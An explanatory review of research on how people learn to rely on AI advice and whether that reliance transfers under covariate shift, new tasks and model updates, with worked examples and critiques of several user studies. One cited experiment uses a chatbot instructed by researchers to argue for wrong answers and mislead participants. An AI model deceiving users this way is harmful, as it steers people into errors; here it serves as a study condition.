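# Does learned reliance on an AI carry over to new tasks and unfamiliar inputs?

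## What people learn from an AI's track record, and what it means for it to transfer

People who take advice from an AI rarely know how it reached its answer. After some use, they judge it by its track record, the right and wrong answers they have seen it give, and they act on that judgment when it gives the next one. Psychologists and engineers studied this kind of learning in pilots and plant operators long before chatbots existed, and much of their vocabulary is still in use. Transfer is the effect of reliance learned in one setting on reliance in another. The second setting may be a new task, a new kind of case, a new version of the AI, or the same task a month later. Transfer helps or harms depending on how well the AI performs in that second setting.

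*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement as a cycle. A case arrives, the AI suggests an answer, the person accepts or overrides it, and the person then sees the result and receives any reward or penalty. In the paper's example, a doctor decides which patients to put in a special, costly outpatient programme, with advice from software that predicts who will soon be back in hospital. The doctor learns from the last step, by finding out what the correct answer was after making the decision. Researchers call this outcome feedback.

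People may learn very little from an AI's track record if they never see the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants answer two-option questions in physics, probability and logic, then discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the opening conversations, the chatbot was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation later followed the chatbot that had been right 67% of the time and the one that had been wrong 21% of the time. Among those who did not see it, the figures were 38% and 48%, so a perfect record did not make people more likely to follow the chatbot. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in Britain to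 rate an AI's verdicts on 15 images of skin lesions, without showing them the true diagnoses. They found no evidence that the ratings moved closer to the AI's real performance as participants saw more cases, although they could not get the statistical model that would have tested this most directly to fit.

Reliance means acting on an AI's output by accepting its answer, moving one's own answer towards it, or handing it the decision. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of each, under the older terms misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost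 their benefits. Lee and See also distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude. An operator can trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, find that researchers still confuse the two, and warn that people may report high trust in a system without relying on it well.

Calibration is how closely a person's belief about the AI's accuracy matches its actual accuracy, either on average or for a given kind of input. A person can be exactly right about the AI's average accuracy and still be wrong about its accuracy on every kind of input they meet.

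### Three things a person can learn

The simplest thing people can learn from an AI's track record is its overall accuracy, such as "right about five times in six". They start with an estimate (their prior belief) and revise it after each result (the revised estimate is the posterior). How much one result should change the estimate depends on how much evidence came before. When people get outcome feedback, they learn the AI's accuracy roughly. At the end of their first experiment, Jones and colleagues asked participants how often the chatbot had said something wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.0 for a chatbot that had been wrong in at most one conversation out of five, 4.6 for one with a mixed record, and 5.6 for one that had been wrong in at least four. These ratings are in the right order but seem too close together, a fault that Lee and See call poor resolution. The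 narrow range may also reflect people's tendency to avoid the ends of such scales, whatever the question.

Those participants had much more trouble identifying the reason for the errors. They rated honest mistakes and deliberate misdirection about equally likely, although the researchers had told the chatbot to mislead. The reason matters for transfer because an AI that is weak in physics may still be good at history, while one instructed to mislead is a danger in both.

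Learning where an AI is strong and where it is weak is harder. Bansal and colleagues call the actual boundary between the two the AI's error boundary, and a person's understanding of it a mental model. They tested whether people can form this mental model from outcomes alone. Online workers watched objects pass along an assembly line while an AI named Marvin judged whether each was defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's verdict gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Pressing a "compute" button instead gave the correct answer but paid nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only where Marvin was right more than 80% of the time. The researchers made the defects random, so workers couldn't learn to spot them and could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed.

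In one version, the AI, called Marvin, failed on small circles. One worker first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override it on those too, made another mistake on a red one, and finally worked out that colour didn't matter. Most of that worker's bad decisions came before round 45. Until then, the worker's map of Marvin's failures was over-fitted, meaning that it left out some cases where Marvin failed. An over-generalized map would have led the worker to distrust Marvin on every small shape, not only circles. Workers as a group improved with practice, and they earned more when a single simple rule described the failures than when it took two. Scores were generally lower when the objects had more visible features.

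This is good evidence that people can learn a map of where an AI fails, under favorable conditions. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, and probably also lost some who tried but never found the rule. Marvin's failures were also more regular than most AIs' failures. A real AI may use information the person can't see, so it may succeed on one case and fail on another that looks the same to the person. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, from December 2025, cites a series of studies in which people struggled to predict an AI's errors from the case in front of them.

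Third, people may form a habit of checking or not checking the AI's answers, and of checking them in a particular way. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) defines a check as an attempt to apply the relevant test to the evidence before seeing the explanation. An attempt counts even if it fails, but copying a correct answer from the AI does not. For example, an AI might assess the claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who seldom exercise, when the only trial studied trained athletes. A person who learns to ask whether the trial's participants match the people in the claim, rather than just remembering the verdict on the drink, can use the same test equally well on a claim about a reading app.

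Trattner offers a theory with simulations and no new data. The earlier research behind it does support one part of the theory, that people watch a machine less closely once it has proved reliable and check its advice more after experiencing its failures. So the habit of checking depends on the AI's overall accuracy. A long run of right answers raises that accuracy and weakens the habit, so people with the best-performing AI get the least practice at noticing its errors.

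### When the mix of inputs changes

Inputs that resemble an AI's training data are in-distribution, or familiar, and inputs that do not are out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar. Covariate shift is a change in which inputs arrive while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. It can occur, for example, when a hospital using an AI trained on older patients' records opens a ward for young adults.

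An AI's overall accuracy is a weighted average, the sum of p(x) × a(x) over all kinds of input, where p(x) is the share of inputs of kind x and a(x) is the AI's accuracy on that kind. Covariate shift changes p(x) but not a(x). An overall figure learned before the shift will therefore generally be wrong after it, but accuracy figures learned for each kind of input will still be correct.

A doctor's estimate of an AI's accuracy can become wrong when the mix of cases changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI is right on 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones, while the doctor alone is right on 75% of both. If 80% of cases are familiar, the AI's overall accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, and a doctor who estimates it at 84% is calibrated on average. If the share of familiar cases then falls to 20%, the AI's accuracy drops to 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. The AI is now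 less accurate than the doctor, but the doctor's estimate is still 84%, which is 18 percentage points too high.

| What the doctor does | Correct when 80% of inputs are familiar | Correct when 20% are familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Decides alone | 75% | 75% |
| Always follows the AI | 84% | 66% |
| Follows the AI on familiar inputs only | 87% | 78% |

Following the AI on unfamiliar inputs is 15 points less accurate than deciding alone. Before the flip, a doctor who has no map and always follows the AI scores only 3 points lower overall than one who has the map, and still does far better than a doctor who ignores the AI. After the flip, the gap between having the map and not having it grows to 12 points, and always following the AI is less accurate than ignoring it. The two strategies are equally accurate, at 75%, when half the inputs are unfamiliar.

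The original track record also makes it hard to learn how the AI's accuracy depends on familiarity. In 100 cases at the original mix, the AI makes 8 errors on the 80 familiar inputs (10%) and 8 on the 20 unfamiliar ones (40%). A doctor who remembers the errors but forgets the successes will recall equal numbers of each, and may well conclude that familiarity makes no difference.

Learned distrust can also cause harm. A doctor who starts with a mostly unfamiliar mix of patients learns that the AI is right 66% of the time and sensibly ignores it. The doctor then loses 9 points by continuing to ignore it when the familiar patients return.

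A map protects against all this only if its regions are fine enough. Suppose the 60% accuracy on unfamiliar inputs is an average of 70% on mildly odd cases and 40% on very odd ones, with twice as many mildly odd cases. If the unfamiliar inputs later become all very odd, the doctor's 60% estimate will be 20 points too high. The overall figure was too high for the same reason: the mix of cases had changed. The doctor must also recognise unfamiliar cases on sight, and experiments are needed to find out whether people can. The habit of checking still works under covariate shift as long as the doctor can judge the new cases. The example assumes this, since it gives the doctor 75% accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. That assumption is generous, because cases that are unfamiliar to the AI may also be unfamiliar to the doctor.

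### Other things that can change

The correct answers may change even when the inputs don't. For example, after a new treatment arrives, patients who used to come back within a month may recover at home. Their records look the same as before, so the AI makes the same prediction, which is now wrong. What a doctor has learned about the AI's overall accuracy goes out of date, and so does what they have learned about which cases it gets right. The second change comes without warning because the inputs look the same. Checking the AI's predictions still works if the doctor uses current evidence rather than memory, which is as out of date as the AI.

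When a doctor who has used an AI to predict readmissions starts asking it about drug doses, the AI's track record no longer describes the kind of inputs it receives. The doctor's starting belief about the new task will usually include some of their belief about the old one. This carry-over is useful if an AI that is good at one task tends to be good at the other, and misleading if not. What the doctor has learned about the AI's accuracy on different types of patients may have no equivalent for drugs. The doctor may also be just as inclined to check the AI's answers but unable to check them in the same way. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compare tasks by how easily a person can confirm an answer. Anyone can check an AI's path through a maze by tracing it, but highlighted words in a hotel review don't let a person confirm the AI's claim that the review is fake. Even a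 person who knows the right test may fail to use it because, as Trattner notes from older research on analogy, people seldom notice unprompted that a new case calls for a rule they know.

A developer may also replace the AI with a newer version under the same name, as usually happens with chatbots. An update that raises overall accuracy can introduce errors on inputs that the old version got right. Users may then underestimate the AI's overall accuracy while still trusting it on some inputs it now gets wrong. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, a 2025 study of students using an AI inside a programming notebook, argues that because of such changes, lessons about what one particular AI knows are likely to become outdated, and that students need practice in revising their picture of whatever system they have. Some of its participants needed more than five failures in a row before they saw that their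 picture was wrong. A habit of checking the AI's answers survives an update better than an estimate of its overall accuracy or a sense of which inputs it gets right, unless the old version was so good that people had stopped checking.

Unlike these other changes, the passage of time can affect reliance even when the AI and the inputs stay the same, because people forget. Retention is how much of a trained belief or habit remains after a delay without further training, and any of the three lessons can fade. A single figure probably outlasts a map with several regions, but that is a guess. For the rules people use in checking, Trattner's model uses a standard account of memory in which each use strengthens a rule, the strength fades between uses, and spaced practice lasts longest. A doctor who stops checking because the AI seems reliable also loses the practice that maintains these rules.

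### Measuring what has transferred

To find out whether a doctor's learning has transferred, a researcher has to watch what the doctor does with the AI's advice in the new setting. How often the doctor's final answer agrees with the AI's is a bad measure of this. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that agreement does not distinguish people who follow the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway.

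Suppose that each case in the example has two possible answers, and that the doctor's errors and the AI's are independent within each kind of input. A doctor who never sees the AI's answer will still agree with it on 70% of familiar inputs (both right on 67.5%, both wrong on 2.5%) and on 55% of unfamiliar ones. When the proportions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs are swapped, overall agreement falls from 67% to 58%. A researcher might mistake that drop for growing caution, although it comes entirely from the change in inputs.

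To measure reliance, researchers need to know what people would have answered without the advice. Most experiments now collect a first answer, show the AI's, and let people revise, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. The share of answers that people change after seeing the advice is called the switch fraction. When the task is to estimate a number, researchers instead use the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their own figure towards the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when the first answer already matches the advice. Older scoring methods count these cases anyway. If a doctor and the AI both start with the same wrong answer and the doctor keeps it, these methods record over-reliance, even though the AI may not have influenced the doctor.

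Unsure people sometimes change their answers by chance, so the share who switch to an AI's answer has to be compared with a baseline. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 61% of participants adopted the chatbot's answer to the last question, which they had felt unsure about, even after seeing it get all four earlier questions wrong. The researchers compared such figures with a chance rate of (1 − c)/2, where c is the participant's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. This rate ranges from zero for someone who is certain to one half for someone with no idea, and it averaged 40% on that question. The advice therefore had a real effect, but one much smaller than 61%. The formula is an assumption about how unsure people behave, which the researchers could have measured with a group that answered twice with no advice in between.

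Researchers also need to count right and wrong advice separately, because a combined score can hide how people respond to each. Two common measures are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The first is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right. The second is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI was not measurably different for right and wrong advice, and people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). Most likely, the explanations made people follow the AI slightly more whether it was right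 or wrong, which raises the overall score whenever the AI is mostly right.

Finally, a test of transfer needs a group with no training, because transfer is the difference in the second setting between people who learned in the first and people who did not. Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the chatbot was high from the first few questions and fell only with evidence of its errors. People who follow an AI faithfully on a new task, after a good record on an old one, may therefore be doing just what newcomers do. And if training makes people follow both right and wrong advice ten points more often, they have learned to rely on the AI more without learning when it is likely to be wrong. Asking them to predict which cases the AI will get wrong tests that knowledge more directly, and *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* recommends this measure over the joint accuracy of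 person and AI.

### Relying too often, or on the wrong cases

Poor results in the new setting can come from following the AI at the wrong rate or from following it in the wrong places. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give a way to tell these apart. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own:

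γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own answer)

They then imagine an ideal chooser who sees the case and both answers, and uses the true odds that each is right to pick between them. This chooser's average score, R, is the benchmark, and its reliance level is defined as the appropriate one. The baseline is the better of the average scores from always following the AI and never following it. The difference between the benchmark and the baseline, Δ, is the potential gain from combining person and AI.

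R<sub>m</sub> is the score the ideal chooser would get if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but could choose in which cases to follow it. The reliance loss is the drop from R to R<sub>m</sub>, which comes purely from relying on the AI at the wrong rate. The discrimination loss is the further drop from R<sub>m</sub> to the person's actual score, which comes from relying on the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by Δ so that they can compare experiments.

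In the example of the doctor after the flip, 20% of patients are familiar, and the ideal chooser sees only whether a patient is familiar. The benchmark is 78% and the baseline is 75%, so Δ is 3 points. Doctor and AI disagree on 42 cases in every 100, of which 6 are familiar and 36 unfamiliar. The ideal chooser follows the AI on the 6 familiar ones, a reliance level of one in seven. A doctor who still always follows the AI scores 66%, which is 12 points below the benchmark, or four times Δ. All of that is reliance loss, because a doctor who follows the AI in every case isn't choosing which cases to follow it on. A colleague who follows the AI on one disagreement in seven, but picks them at random, has the right reliance level and therefore no reliance loss. Yet the colleague scores 73.7%, worse than a doctor who never consults the AI. Advice to "trust it less" would help the first doctor considerably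 but could gain the colleague at most 1.3 points, whereas learning to follow the AI only on familiar patients would gain the colleague 4.3.

This distinction changes the interpretation of earlier results. In a separate experiment with multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people followed the AI more than the ideal chooser would have, but that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Their main calculation treats the observed outcomes as knowable in advance, which overstates how well the ideal chooser could do and so inflates the discrimination loss, but they report that a more cautious calculation led to the same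 conclusions.

They also reanalyzed an experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark barely rose above the baseline, so participants could gain almost nothing by telling good advice from bad. In a transfer study with an AI like that, people who had learned only to accept the AI's advice would get top scores.

### Sound decisions with bad results

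Over-reliance and under-reliance, as defined above, depend on whether the AI turned out to be right. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object to it. For example, an AI recommends two identical loan applications and a bank officer approves both. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded definition, the officer relied appropriately on the AI in the first case and over-relied in the second, though no one could have told the applications apart. Similarly, someone who is right 60% of the time is sensible to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, but under this definition doing so is a mistake on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when the person follows an AI that can be expected to do better than they would, and declines to follow one expected to do worse.

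When the mix of cases changes, grading reliance by outcomes can mislead even without bad luck. Suppose the doctor with the map follows the AI only on familiar patients. In 200 cases at the original mix, this doctor gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one 12 times and rejects the AI's right answer for a wrong one 6 times. After the mix flips, the counts are 3 and 24. A researcher who grades by outcomes would report that over-reliance had fallen by three quarters and under-reliance had quadrupled. But the doctor's policy hasn't changed, and in both periods it is the best one available to someone who can tell only whether a patient is familiar. Reporting results separately for familiar and unfamiliar patients avoids this error.

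Strategy-grading is difficult because, as Fok and Weld note, expected performance depends on what information is used to estimate it. They list the AI's past performance, the features of the present case, the AI's answer, and its explanation if that allows the answer to be checked. If a doctor has seen only familiar patients, following the AI on the first unfamiliar one is reasonable given the record so far but unwise given the AI's real accuracy. Guo and colleagues' ideal chooser knows the true odds, which no newcomer could. Comparing people with it is a good way to measure how much is lost when reliance fails to transfer, but a harsh way to judge their decisions.

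All of these measures are hard to apply to conversations with a chatbot. The advice comes over many turns, it may be partly right, and a question about a career or a marriage may have no correct answer to score against. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore propose calling reliance appropriate when the person relied on the AI and got the result they wanted. This still grades reliance by its outcome, though over a longer period, so any single user's result could still be due to luck. Averaging over thousands of users would correct for luck, but not for a change in what those users were asking about, which is the kind of change that made the doctor look so stubborn.

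## Reliance on inputs unlike the AI's training data

After the mix of patients changed, the doctor in the earlier example did best by following the AI only on patients like those in its training data. This requires the doctor to know which patients those are, and they may not be the ones the doctor finds familiar. An input can be unusual for the AI, for the person, for both or for neither.

Suppose a pathologist reads tissue slides with help from an AI trained on slides from other hospitals. The slides are familiar to the pathologist but new to the AI, because hospitals differ in how they prepare and scan tissue. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) tested diagnostic models on data from a hospital excluded from their training data. The models' AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one,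 fell by 7% on average. Their Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities they give, rose by 22%. The pathologist could learn of this risk only from information outside the slide, such as a list of the hospitals that supplied the training slides.

A newly qualified doctor who sees a rare rash for the first time may feel lost, but would be wrong to rely less on the AI for that reason if it has trained on thousands of pictures of the rash. If the disease has only just appeared, it is new to both the doctor and the AI, and feeling lost is then a good reason to doubt the AI. A common mole photographed in the clinic that supplied the training pictures is familiar to both, so the doctor can judge the AI by its usual track record.

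Feeling lost is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to whether to rely on the AI. People feel lost both with the rare rash, where the AI is most useful, and with the new disease, where it is least trustworthy. Feeling at ease is no better a guide, since the pathologist feels at ease with every slide the AI gets wrong. To tell these situations apart, people need to know something about the AI's training data, and chatbot users rarely do.

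The visible difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs may not be what causes an AI's errors. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) discusses AIs that are moved from photographs taken by clinicians to photographs taken by patients. It cites earlier work by Rikhye and colleagues, who traced most of the resulting errors to a different mix of skin conditions rather than to image quality. A dermatologist will naturally blame the blur in a phone picture, and so may trust the AI too little on a blurred picture of a common condition and too much on a sharp picture of a rare one. Two of the three models that Dolphin and Knowles tested also got worse when they received structured information about the patient along with the picture, though most doctors would expect extra information to help.

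### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, used three prediction tasks to study what people do when an AI is given inputs unlike its training data. In the pretrial task, participants read a defendant's profile and predicted whether that person would break the terms of release before trial by being arrested again or failing to appear in court. In the reoffending task, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Profiles in both tasks had seven features, including age, race and criminal record. In the third task, participants read a short biography from the web and predicted whether the person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

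The researchers created unfamiliar inputs by keeping younger defendants and shorter biographies out of the training data. The pretrial AI trained only on defendants aged 25 or over, the reoffending AI only on those aged 26 or over, and the profession AI only on biographies of at least 281 characters. The researchers compared several ways of dividing the data and kept the ones that produced the widest gap in AI accuracy, which was reasonable because they wanted participants to be able to notice the difference. The falls in accuracy in the table below are therefore steeper than an arbitrary division would give.

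| Task | AI, familiar | AI, unfamiliar | People alone, familiar | People alone, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,296 online workers for each task and divided them at random into six groups of 216. Every participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The groups differed in the help they had during a short training phase and during the test that followed:

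- The control group saw two practice cases and never saw the AI at all.
- Two groups saw the AI's predictions and explanations during training, then took the test without them. One had static explanations, which highlight the features that mattered. The other had interactive ones, which let participants edit a profile and watch the prediction change.
- Three groups had the AI's predictions on screen in the test as well as in training. One had static explanations throughout, one had interactive explanations throughout, and one went from interactive to static.

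Every group did worse than the AI alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. The groups did about as well as the AI on younger defendants, mainly because the AI itself did worse on those cases, but they still did worse than the AI on short biographies.

The researchers also counted how often participants gave the same answer as the AI. In the two tasks about defendants, agreement was about 10 points lower on the younger defendants than on the older ones. For biographies, the difference was less than 4 points, usually less than 2, and agreement tended to be higher on the short ones, where the AI was weaker. Liu and colleagues suggest that people judging defendants seemed to recognise that the AI was more likely to be wrong on unfamiliar cases. If so, people can spot a shift in the data with no warning and very little practice.

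### Agreement with an AI that people never saw

The control group's results are a problem for this reading. Its members' answers also matched the AI's less often on younger defendants, and the difference was statistically significant in both tasks. These participants never saw the AI's predictions, so they cannot have noticed anything about it. Their agreement fell for some other reason, which presumably affected the other five groups too.

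Part of the 10-point fall in agreement follows from the accuracy rates alone, as with the doctor who never saw the AI's answers. If the control group's errors had been independent of the AI's, the two would have agreed in the pretrial task on 0.609 × 0.684 + 0.391 × 0.316 = 54% of older defendants and, by the same calculation, 51% of younger ones. This 3-point difference accounts for about a third of the fall.

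Most of the rest probably comes from people and the AI judging defendants in similar ways. Liu and colleagues found that, on older defendants in the pretrial task, participants agreed with the AI no more often when it was right than when it was wrong. If the control group also agreed at the same rate, p, in both cases, then its accuracy of 60.9% must equal 68.4% × p + 31.6% × (1 − p), where 68.4% is the AI's accuracy. That makes p about 80%. The estimate is sensitive to this assumption. If people agreed five points more often when the AI was right, overall agreement would be about 74%. Both figures are far above 54%, so people and the AI were evidently making many of the same mistakes. Asked which features had influenced them, participants in the other groups mostly named past failures to appear, past arrests and past convictions, which are also the features most closely correlated with the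 outcome. A linear model that adds up a weight for each feature would rely on the same ones. Younger defendants have had less time to build up a record, which may give people and the AI less basis for agreement.

The group that trained with static explanations and then took the test without the AI's predictions is a better comparison than the control, because it had the same preparation as the group that kept the predictions on screen. In the reoffending task, agreement with the AI fell significantly in all three groups that took the test without predictions, but in only one of the three groups that had them. If people distrusted the AI on younger defendants, agreement should have fallen most among those who could see its predictions and reject them, so this result doesn't support the idea that people were discounting its advice. It also doesn't prove that seeing the predictions reduced the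 fall, because the researchers tested each group separately and did not test the difference between the falls.

The same objection applies to a second finding. In all six pretrial groups, participants agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people can detect an AI's mistakes more accurately on unfamiliar cases. But the control group showed the same pattern, so a simpler explanation is that the AI's mistakes about young defendants looked less like the mistakes people make.

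Comparing the groups on the same cases is a more useful way to see whether the AI influenced anyone. On younger defendants in the pretrial task, the three groups with predictions on screen agreed with the AI's wrong answers significantly more often than the control group did. The same was true for short biographies. So people did adopt the AI's errors on unfamiliar inputs. The published comparisons do not settle whether they did so more or less than on familiar inputs, which is the question that matters for transfer. Participants also did not record a first answer that would show when someone changed their mind.

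The biography results can also be explained without a change in reliance. People working alone were more accurate on short biographies than on long ones (68.4% vs. 63.5%), while the AI was less accurate (76.6% vs. 84.1%). If their errors were independent, both would be right on 53% of long biographies and 52% of short ones. Agreement should therefore have stayed almost flat, as it did. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may have turned to the AI because a short text gave them too little to go on. The higher accuracy of people who had only the short text counts somewhat against this explanation, although people can be more accurate and feel less sure. Overall agreement rose significantly only in the group that saw predictions with static explanations throughout. This is weak evidence that people relied more on the AI where it was less accurate, because the effect was small and was not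 significant in the other two groups that saw predictions.

Participants also had little to gain from noticing the shift. On young defendants in the pretrial task, the AI was right 55.0% of the time and people alone 55.9%, so someone who always followed the AI would have been only about one percentage point less accurate than people working alone. On short biographies, the AI had become less accurate, but following it was still better than working alone, by 8 percentage points. None of the three tasks reproduced the dangerous case in which a doctor's AI goes from clearly better than the doctor to clearly worse.

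### What six examples can teach

Participants had almost no experience of the AI's accuracy to carry over to unfamiliar inputs. The groups that trained with the AI saw six examples in the tasks about defendants and five in the biography task, and learned the correct answer after each. The researchers had used ten in pilot studies, but online workers complained that the experiment took too long. They chose examples that highlighted the features the AI relied on, so the AI's score on them was not meant to fairly represent its accuracy.

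People can learn very little about an AI's accuracy from six outcomes. On average, an AI that is right 68% of the time will get about four of them right, and one that is right 55% of the time will get a little over three. Even feedback on all 20 test cases, which participants did not get, would often have misled them. By chance alone, about 35% of participants in the pretrial task would have seen the AI do at least as well on their ten young defendants as on their ten older ones. Someone who has worked with an AI for a year and seen how hundreds of cases ended might behave quite differently.

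When people disagreed with the AI, they relied on their sense of whether its reasons were plausible. Liu and colleagues asked 15 people recruited through university mailing lists to think aloud while they worked. One rejected a prediction because the AI had counted a drug offence against a defendant, and drug offences seemed minor. Another could not see why a violent offence should make someone *more* likely to keep to the terms of release. The researchers guess that people facing serious charges behave carefully because they have more to lose. The AI had found a real pattern in ordinary data, but, as with the rare rash, it looked like an error to someone who had not seen it before.

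### More reliance where the AI is worse

Another 2021 experiment, by Chiang and Yin, tested reliance under covariate shift. According to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), people relied on the AI more on out-of-distribution inputs, where it performed worse. Lai, Carton and colleagues call the result surprising but don't give the size of the effect.

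This conflicts much less with Liu and colleagues' results on defendants if the fall in agreement they found is not counted as a fall in reliance. Their remaining evidence is the rise in agreement on short biographies and the smaller fall in agreement among people who could see the reoffending predictions, and both slightly favour Chiang and Yin's finding. That still leaves the question of why anyone would rely more on an AI exactly where it is failing.

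One possible answer is that people compare the AI with themselves, so a fall in self-confidence can raise reliance even if the AI is no more accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person believes the AI is right 70% of the time on all cases. On familiar cases the person expects to be right 75% of the time and ignores the AI. On unfamiliar cases the person expects to be right only 60% of the time and starts following it. If that 60% estimate is accurate but the AI is right on only 50% of the unfamiliar cases, following it lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. The person's choice follows logically from their beliefs, but they have allowed for the harder cases only when estimating their own accuracy, not the AI's. *Warnings and Endorsements* starts from a related hypothesis, that people adjust an AI's predictions by too similar an amount on typical and outlying inputs.

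This explanation predicts that reliance will rise most when a case is unusual for both the person and the AI. Liu and colleagues' data can't confirm it. Younger defendants were harder for both people and the AI, by about 5 points in each task. In the reoffending task, agreement fell less among people who had predictions on screen, which fits the explanation. In the pretrial task, agreement fell significantly in every group, which could happen whether reliance rose, fell or stayed the same.

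The two studies may also have given participants different cues. Liu and colleagues' participants could see each defendant's age, but age is a useful warning only to someone who knows that the AI was trained on older people. Liu and colleagues describe Chiang and Yin's experiment as a study of people who know the data have shifted. Such people know more than Liu and colleagues' participants did, but they still don't know how much the AI's accuracy has changed on the case in front of them. They may conclude that the AI is weaker, or just that the task has become harder and help would be welcome.

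Finally, people may lack the feedback that would correct them. Even if developers report a model's accuracy, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) point out in *To Err Is AI!* that the figure comes from a fixed set of test data and may not hold for the inputs that users bring. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people with little information about a model's performance judge it by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident.

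That rule works well if the person's confident answers are usually right and the AI makes different mistakes from the person. It could work very well for the pathologist with the ordinary-looking slides, who still feels sure of most of them and would rightly lose trust in the AI when it began to contradict obvious diagnoses. The rule works less well for a new disease, because the pathologist has few confident answers to compare with the AI's and so has little reason to revise an old, favourable opinion of it. It fails where people and the AI share the same mistakes. In the pretrial task, people who never saw the AI would have agreed with it on about 80% of older defendants, although it was right on only 68% of them. If agreement was 10 points lower on younger defendants, it was about 70%, while the AI was right on only 55%. Anyone who judged accuracy by agreement would have seen that the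 AI was getting worse but would still have thought it much more accurate than it was. This is a rough extension of Lu and Yin's finding, which concerns only the cases where people feel sure.

### People who can judge the answer for themselves

When the inputs are unusual for the AI but familiar to the person, a person who can check the AI's answers does not need to wait for the outcome to learn whether they are right. Lai and colleagues tested something close to this with 240 online workers acting as content moderators. Participants searched a collection of comments for a keyword, looked at how an AI classified the results, and decided whether to let the AI flag toxic comments containing that word. In this approach, which the researchers call conditional delegation, people specify in advance which comments they think the AI can be trusted to handle.

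The experiment included one AI trained on comments from the same community and another trained on different data. The main measure was precision, the share of flagged comments that were toxic. Participants' rules made both AIs more precise than they were alone. With the rules, the AI trained on the community's comments also did better than the usual manual method, which flags every comment containing a listed word. People could find where even the AI trained on different data was more reliable, but this didn't improve it enough to beat the manual method.

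This is the most encouraging result so far, and much of it is due to the task. Most people can judge for themselves whether a comment is toxic, but nobody can tell from a defendant's profile whether the person will reoffend. Participants' whole job was also to explore the AI, and they had the time and tools to do so before relying on it. Lai and colleagues measured how well people chose where to use an AI, not how people who had grown used to one AI reacted when its inputs changed.

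They do mention an episode that comes closer to that. They once installed a version of their model on a Reddit forum, where it reported comments that it predicted were toxic. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms. The moderators knew their forum's standards well and saw every false alarm. This is only an anecdote, but it shows that people can stop relying on an AI completely when its errors are frequent and easy to recognise. An AI that overlooked toxic comments instead might have stayed in use longer, since the moderators would not have received a report each time it missed one.

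Expertise does not always have this effect. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers who have studied people working with AI in safety-critical jobs since 2020 report that bad predictions tend to make experts in several disciplines perform worse. If experts reliably recognised bad advice, they would lose some time but not much accuracy. The same article cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which software developers took 19% longer on their tasks with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the study still shows that experienced people doing familiar work can be wrong about whether AI is helping them.

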